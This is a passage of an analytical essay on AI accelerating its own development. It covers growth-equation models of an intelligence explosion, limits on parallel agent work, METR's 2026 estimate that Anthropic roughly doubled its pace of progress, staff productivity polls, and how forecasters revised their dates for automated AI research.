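Labs could respond by shortening training runs or by improving existing models through post-training, which is quicker. In Forethought's example, a lab could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to make each run three times shorter while using ten times as much effective compute. Labs choose run length partly by weighing the cost of chips against the value of finishing early, and a model that arrives late is worth little when progress is very fast. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right for the early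 stages, when labs need to shorten runs only a little. For doublings that take days, a lab would need either very short training runs or a way to make large improvements without them, and nobody has shown that either is possible.

### How many agents can usefully work at once

The growth equation also gives absurd results when research labour increases suddenly. With 10,000 agents per human researcher, the central estimate of OpenAI's capacity, and a λ of 1.40, progress would be about 400,000 times as fast, and software quality would double every 30 seconds. Even with a λ of 0.5, it would double every 33 hours. Chan and colleagues avoid such results by starting from today's pace, and they acknowledge that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

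*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a correction that assumes a limit on how much research effort a lab can use productively at any moment. For example, however many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they know what to try next. The limit rises with better ways of dividing and combining work, such as simulators that allow many tests at once and software that coordinates teams of agents.

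The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the supply of agents, the usual condition of r > 1 still applies. If it rises more slowly than the supply of agents but faster than the software improves, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Historical estimates of r remain useful because an r below 1 rules out an explosion in every case, but in Trammell's model an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce one.

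Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more experiments but doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. This should be easier for them than for people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a large team less useful than expected for its size.

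Some evidence suggests that today's agents are already close to such a limit. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, compares experiments on teams of agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. He finds that adding agents often helps teams solve a problem faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones, and that the benefit may stop growing. He also notes that token use at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured research labour and experiments measured progress, that would imply a λ of about 0.1. But tokens are a poor measure of work done, and the number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips.

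OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is an apparent counterexample, since it came from about 10,000 agents working together. It shows that a very large team can solve an extremely hard problem, but we don't know how much the team's size contributed, because 100 agents running the same model might also have succeeded with more time.

Naam's evidence concerns current agents, but the outcome of a fully automated loop depends on how fast teamwork among agents improves. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. A lab could run this test now, and repeating it with better coordination software would show whether the software changes how many agents can usefully work together.

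Labs also have ways around the limit. They could use efficiency gains to make each agent think faster instead of running more copies, so reasoning steps that have to happen in order would take less time. They could also make agents more intelligent or train them to approach problems differently from one another. But none of this would shorten an experiment whose length depends on chip speed.

### Adding a hardware loop

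So far the number and quality of chips have been held fixed. If agents also designed better chips, the software and hardware loops would reinforce each other. Davidson, Halperin and two co-authors (2026) studied both kinds of research together and, according to Chan and colleagues, found that automating both fast enough could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

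Two loops make acceleration easier, as an extended version of the growth equation shows. In this version, research labour depends on software quality multiplied by computing power. If each has its own returns to research effort, progress accelerates when the two values of r add up to more than 1. With a software r of 0.7, progress fades on fixed chips, but it would accelerate if the hardware r were above 0.3.

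Past returns in hardware have been far higher. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks they may be somewhat too high. These estimates compare the fall in the price of computing with total research spending, which covers equipment as well as researchers. Adding AI agents without adding equipment would therefore achieve less.

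The hardware loop is also much slower, since a better chip design adds no research labour until a lab has the chips. In the example with an r of 1.39, the software loop raises the pace of progress tenfold in 17 months, before most of those chips would arrive. Hardware would matter more if software progress slowed, because a new generation of chips could then speed it up again.

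## Whether AI is already accelerating AI progress

A lab can look for acceleration by comparing its models' current rate of improvement with an earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence of this kind. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

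This estimate is for the pace of progress, not for how much faster researchers work, so it already reflects slow experiments, long training runs and everything else that stops a lab from speeding up as much as its researchers do.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff put in the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs at Anthropic. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and spending on agents' inference. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

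METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The public can check very little of the argument. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

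According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Even so, after seeing the redacted evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled. They still disagreed with one another, however, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

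### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is a capability index. Epoch AI developed the original version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to compare models that had taken different tests. It uses a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

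On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of five points corresponds to roughly doubling the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete reliably. By that rule, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 2.3 months at 1.9 times that rate, or nearly 27 points a year.

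METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's own measure of AI progress, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The index works best for tasks with clear answers, because benchmarks need a way to score results. Agents also do best on these tasks, so a lab could gain many points without improving as much at choosing research directions or judging open-ended work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. It thinks the index may exaggerate the real improvement, though it also saw signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in models' practical impact.

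Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks. If *a* is 0.2, models 10, 20 and 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The last 10 points of capability add less than two percentage points to the score, so a few faulty questions could make a large difference to the index. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

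### How much the result depends on the analysis

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within METR's main analysis. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

The measured rate of AI progress can depend on choices such as which models an analyst includes. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated across the industry, it prepared the data in four ways. One included only models that beat every earlier model, and another included the main numbered releases from three companies.

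Estimates of how much AI is accelerating AI progress depend partly on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the codenames of three of these models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

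These models help distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was less capable and fell back on the old trend line. The public models alone are therefore consistent with Mythos being a one-off gain, after which progress continued at its old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models make this explanation untenable. They make it much less likely, but three models from a four-month period can't show how long the faster pace will last.

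The rate of progress in the earlier period is also uncertain. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the estimated acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and it offers two explanations for the difference from 1.9. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

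OpenAI's figures are closer to 1.4 than to 1.9. Its index growth is 16.4 points a year, 17% above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 14 for the frontier. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different models and periods, but it gives some reason to think that the acceleration has been smaller at OpenAI than at Anthropic, or at least that the index reflects less of it.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

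METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase and other causes for 0.18. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, because training compute kept growing at a rate that did not speed up. Other possible causes remain, such as more staff, more experiment compute, better data, or a few important discoveries by people. METR saw data on several of these, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing so much to AI.

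The timing casts doubt on the 80% figure. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models were making the company's progress 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. If those estimates are right, AI could not have caused most of the near-doubling that began in October 2025, and METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR can be right about October 2026 only if the other causes faded and AI's contribution grew enough to replace them. This is possible, since Claude was leading far more of Anthropic's research and development by August than in February, but the public evidence doesn't show that it happened.

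Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps them mostly as an assistant. Agents can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though the researchers saw "signs of life". So if METR is right, a lab can double its pace while people still direct nearly all the important work.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is still some evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic, but the details needed to judge its strength are redacted.

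### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research.

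In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

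That criticism seems fair. The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice, but a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that Anthropic was well below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

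By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's numbers don't quite establish that. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than the average, the 1.9 on METR's measure would be lower on Anthropic's. But the policy also counts progress that the company expects, which makes the threshold easier to meet. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

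### How reliable the staff's own estimates are

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In March, the median estimate for Mythos Preview was about four times.

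METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for providing little evidence about the level of risk, citing, among other reasons, its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. When Anthropic asked about Claude Opus 4.6, only 16 people replied, and their estimates of extra output ranged from 30% to 700%.

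The May review also cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 developers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

In other words, they thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate by the same factor, their 12-fold gain is about eightfold. But there is no good reason to expect the factor to stay the same. People may find it harder to imagine working without AI now that they use it for nearly everything.

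A newer experiment was inconclusive. METR (2026) found that AI reduced task times by only about 4% for newly recruited developers, and the margin of error included a slowdown. But some developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI dropped out of the comparison, so the true effect could be much larger. These experiments used models from 2025, so they are better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than that Anthropic's staff gain little from the models of late 2026.

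### How 12 times can become twice

Even a real 12-fold gain could leave the pace of progress only about twice as fast. Cotra explains this in three steps.

Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, and AI researchers speed up only the software part. If each normally supplies half of progress, software progress has to triple to double the total:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2

If software supplies two thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole increase.

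Software progress needs both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes they matter about equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in pace requires a four- to ninefold researcher speed-up.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A lab then needs more and more labour to hold its new pace, and it can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to provide the rest. Cotra therefore raises the estimate of the researcher speed-up Anthropic needs today to around tenfold. This means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

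The table applies the first two steps in reverse to show what each estimate of researcher speed-up would imply. It leaves out the third step, which would lower the results.

| Researcher speed-up | Pace of software progress | Overall pace if software supplies half of progress | Overall pace if it supplies two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (Kwa's simplest model, for April to June) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
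| 8 (the polls, reduced for exaggeration) | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 12 (the polls as reported) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Cotra finds it striking that the necessary tenfold speed-up is so close to the 12-fold reports. The closeness shows that the reports and METR's estimate are compatible, but it is weak confirmation of either. Kwa's much lower figure fits the 1.4 that METR found with all developers included. Estimates of researchers' speed-up that differ fourfold imply less than a twofold difference in the pace, so an uncertain measurement of the pace is weak evidence of how fast the researchers have become. Under the rule of thumb that Kwa cites, a speed-up of only 3.5 would double the pace.

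METR's estimate also bears on how much experiment compute limits research. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weight, software progress can at most double on fixed compute. The overall pace could then rise to at most 1.5 or 1.7 times the old one. METR's central figures imply that AI alone already raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which suggests the limit is higher. They don't rule out the lower limit, because the lower end of METR's range is consistent with it and Anthropic's experiment compute was also growing.

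### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

AI can accelerate a lab's progress without that acceleration being self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can drive it without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Those inputs were growing during the year METR studied, and without that growth Anthropic's pace might have risen less, or fallen.

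The paper puts the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity per ECI point of model capability. It estimates from the gains AI engineers have reported that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though the paper finds ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

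To see why there is a threshold, suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds five points to the index and makes the next doubling twice as much work. These numbers are invented, but they fit the threshold. If each point raises productivity by 15%, five points raise it by a factor of 1.15^5, or 2.01, so the next doubling takes about the same time. If each point raises productivity by 9%, five points raise it only 1.54-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.3 times as long.

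METR's assessment has newer numbers for this test. Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025. If its models gained 14 points a year until October 2025 and 26.6 points a year after that, they gained about 36 points between the agent's release and October 2026. A 12-fold rise in productivity over those 36 points is about 7% a point. Reaching the threshold of 15% a point would have required a 150-fold rise. The doubled pace makes the threshold harder to reach in this calculation because it spreads the same rise in productivity over more points.

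The most recent months look different, because the reported productivity gain doubled from six-fold to 12-fold between the Mythos 5 poll and October. A doubling meets the threshold if it happens within five points, which take about 2.3 months at the current pace. If the polls were two months apart, the reported gain rose by 17% a point, just above the threshold. If they were four months apart, it rose by 8%, which is below it. This calculation relies entirely on the kind of poll that METR distrusts, so it can't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it does show that the loop could cross it without a dramatic change in how fast staff say they are speeding up.

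The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a score, from the broad ones that matter for most economic work. A loop could sustain itself in the narrow capabilities while the broad ones improved much more slowly. An index made of well-specified tasks would mostly measure the narrow ones.

### Naam's estimate and METR's later figures

Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, concluding that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the paper's figures, it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger (15 ÷ 9).

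Much of Naam's case concerns how little agents do alone. At OpenAI, agents working without help completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they could do with 80% reliability was no greater in July than the average for the first seven months of the year. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. Naam argues that a fully autonomous loop would have to complete a long series of tasks, some of which take people weeks or months.

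This is good evidence that full automation was not close in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development, because METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people. Agents that constantly need help can still contribute a lot to the next model.

A simple calculation allows a rough comparison with METR's figures. Let *s* be the amount of further progress that one unit of progress leads to. In the earlier example where each gain was half the size of the last, *s* was 0.5. An initial unit of progress becomes

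1 + s + s² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

as long as *s* is below 1, and the loop supplies a share *s* of the total. At 1, the loop sustains itself. A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger has an *s* of between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should be supplying 10–20% of current progress.

The next table applies METR's 80% guess to several estimates of the pace. For example, if the pace is 1.9 and AI contributes 0.72, AI's share of current progress is 0.72/1.9, or 38%.

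| Pace compared with before | Basis | AI's share of current progress | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | OpenAI's index growth against Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 12% | 8.5 |
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range for Anthropic | 18% | 5.4 |
| 1.4 | METR, all developers | 23% | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | METR, Anthropic's index | 38% | 2.6 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range for Anthropic | 53% | 1.9 |

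Naam's range corresponds to a pace 1.14 to 1.33 times the old one. That looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, unless the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range. It fits OpenAI well if AI caused 80% of the smaller acceleration there too.

The calculation leaves out the delay between building a model and benefiting from it. If the models that help Anthropic today were built while progress still ran at the old pace, AI's contribution of 0.72 should be compared with 1 instead of 1.9. The loop would then need to be only 1.4 times stronger.

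Part of AI's contribution, however, comes from running more agents rather than from better models, because labs have been giving their agents far more inference compute. A self-improvement loop on a fixed stock of chips would lose that part. To separate the two, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside a lab and how much the lab spends on running its agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists both among its highest-priority figures for companies to publish. METR saw data on both at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

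## What forecasters expect and why they disagree

Forecasts made since 2020 give dates from early 2027 to the 2050s. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some of it arises because forecasters give similar names to different events. At least four events come up:

- AI does most of the research work, while people still choose directions or check results.
- AI does research with no people involved, up to building its own successor.
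- The pace of progress triples, whoever does the work.
- Automated research compresses years of progress into months.

Full automation and faster research needn't happen together. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace while people still direct the important work, so a lab might triple its pace that way too. A lab could also remove people from research entirely and go no faster, if its agents had mediocre ideas or too few chips to test them. Forecasters who expect research without people by 2028 therefore don't contradict those who doubt that labs will ever make years of progress in months.

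### A tripled pace by 2029

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute combines growth in chips with better methods, so either heavier spending or automated research could cause such growth. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

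The deadline makes the question's condition harder to meet than it sounds, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If progress in 2027 ran at twice the 2018–2024 average, it would have to run at four times that average in 2028.

The study also asked participants what evidence would change their minds. When asked to suppose that AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median forecast to 18%, while the experts' median moved only slightly, to 20.5%. Neither group expected to learn much from superhuman scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected such scores by 2027.

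The two groups differed far more about consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' was below 0.5% for all four, and a gap remained even under the assumption that the pace tripled. So people can agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree widely about its consequences. With so few participants, though, one or two different answers could shift a median considerably.

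### Research with no people involved

Clark's forecast, a better than 60% chance by the end of 2028, rests on a judgment about many benchmarks rather than a forecasting model. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. When Anthropic gave its models a small training program to speed up, they made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Agents do less well at fine-tuning small models. The best scored 25–28%, while versions produced by human teams scored 51%.

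Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new research ideas, but thinks it could improve itself more slowly without them. The forecast could therefore come true without an intelligence explosion. Clark did not expect it to come true in 2026, and thinks a model that trains its own successor will probably appear first among smaller, cheaper models.

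Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though that judgment doesn't include a date. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs.

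The sample probably overstates how worried AI researchers are in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also defined automated AI research loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Today's agents arguably do that already, but they are far from Clark's milestone.

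### Years of progress in months

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts where Clark's forecast ends. It simulates what would happen if AI replaced a lab's researchers and supplied 900 times as much research labour, as in Forethought's earlier interviews. Each of the simulation's many runs draws its inputs at random from ranges that Forethought's researchers consider plausible.

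| Progress at recent rates | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are the chances of a large jump if full automation happens, so they can't be used to estimate when automation will arrive. If Clark's 60% and Forethought's 60% were both right, the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 followed by at least three years of progress in one year would be about 36%.

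The simulation assumes that labs stop adding chips after automation. They would probably keep adding them, which would make progress faster than simulated. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risks, and such pauses would make progress slower. Forethought doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers.

### The AI 2027 authors' changing dates

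AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, forecasts both the date and the speed. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

The authors have since moved their dates in both directions. Their new model, released in December 2025 and described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their old one did. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), citing the Guardian, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines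 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in some of the press coverage.

By April, the forecast dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

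METR's report on Anthropic then led forecasters to change their dates substantially. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Such a company might still employ people, so the milestone differs slightly from Clark's.

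| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

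The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because nearly all rely on data from Anthropic. The February date is also the least reliable. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4%, so the filter keeps only unusual runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They say they could not draw strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

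Some forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi worries that some people are overreacting to the new evidence and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

### How the forecasts have fared

Several forecasters seem to have expected too little from 2026. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's central estimate of the total speedup at Anthropic is 1.9, and AI's contribution, about 80% of the gain, would alone give about 1.7. However, METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3, in which case the same share would give 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. METR's estimate for all developers is 1.4, which would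 give 1.32, just above his range. His prediction looks too low, but the evidence is too uncertain to confirm that.

A forecast from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also looks too late. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once agents could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which was four years away on the trend at the time. If METR is right, a large speed-up came about three years earlier than that, with agents that still needed constant help. The mistake was to assume that agents would have to work alone for weeks before they could speed up research much.

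Older forecasts predicted even later dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it, and arrived at the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that when Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. The post describes even 2043 as rather late, though its author also worked on AI 2027. Cotra has since moved much further toward early dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

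Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. When the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario, it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed overall, but that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what it had predicted, according to figures quoted by Second Thoughts. The project later explained that its estimate of the boost in early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published its experiment, in which AI slowed developers down. It put the actual boost in late 2025 at about the level of that early estimate.

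The same forecasters now calculate from METR's estimate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's effect on research grew extremely fast in 2026, or at least one of these measurements is badly wrong, or both.

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. Agents at Anthropic were still mainly assisting people in October, so the prediction will probably prove too early.

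Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029 and now also expects it in 2027. thezvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described what was happening. Other forecasts concern harm rather than the speed of research. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. The magazine reports that most people in the AI safety community still think such extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months.

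A single report, with most of its best evidence redacted, moved Lifland's median by about three years. That may have been the right response, but it suggests that the next good measurement could shift forecasts by years again, in either direction.

### How small changes turn a fading loop into an explosion

Much of the disagreement among forecasts of what happens after automation comes from different values for r, the returns to research effort. To estimate r, Forethought started from 1.4, the value for past research in computer vision. It doubled this because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then multiplied by 1.45 for post-training. Finally, it lowered the result to 1.2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips and for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030.

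Two of those steps are especially uncertain. Forethought's factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The 1.45 for post-training is a judgment, and 1.2 or 1.7 would be about as easy to defend.

In Forethought's simulation, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

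times as long as the one before. Here *p* is the number of times the pace doubles when research labour doubles, and its median is 0.3. The value of r then falls a little with each doubling, reaching zero when software can improve no further. The table applies these equations to three sets of inputs. All three start with software improving eight times as fast as in recent years and reach the limit after 11 years' worth of progress, which are Forethought's median values.

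| | Lower inputs | Forethought's medians | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for capability | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Factor for post-training | 1.2 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| Resulting r | 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.76 |
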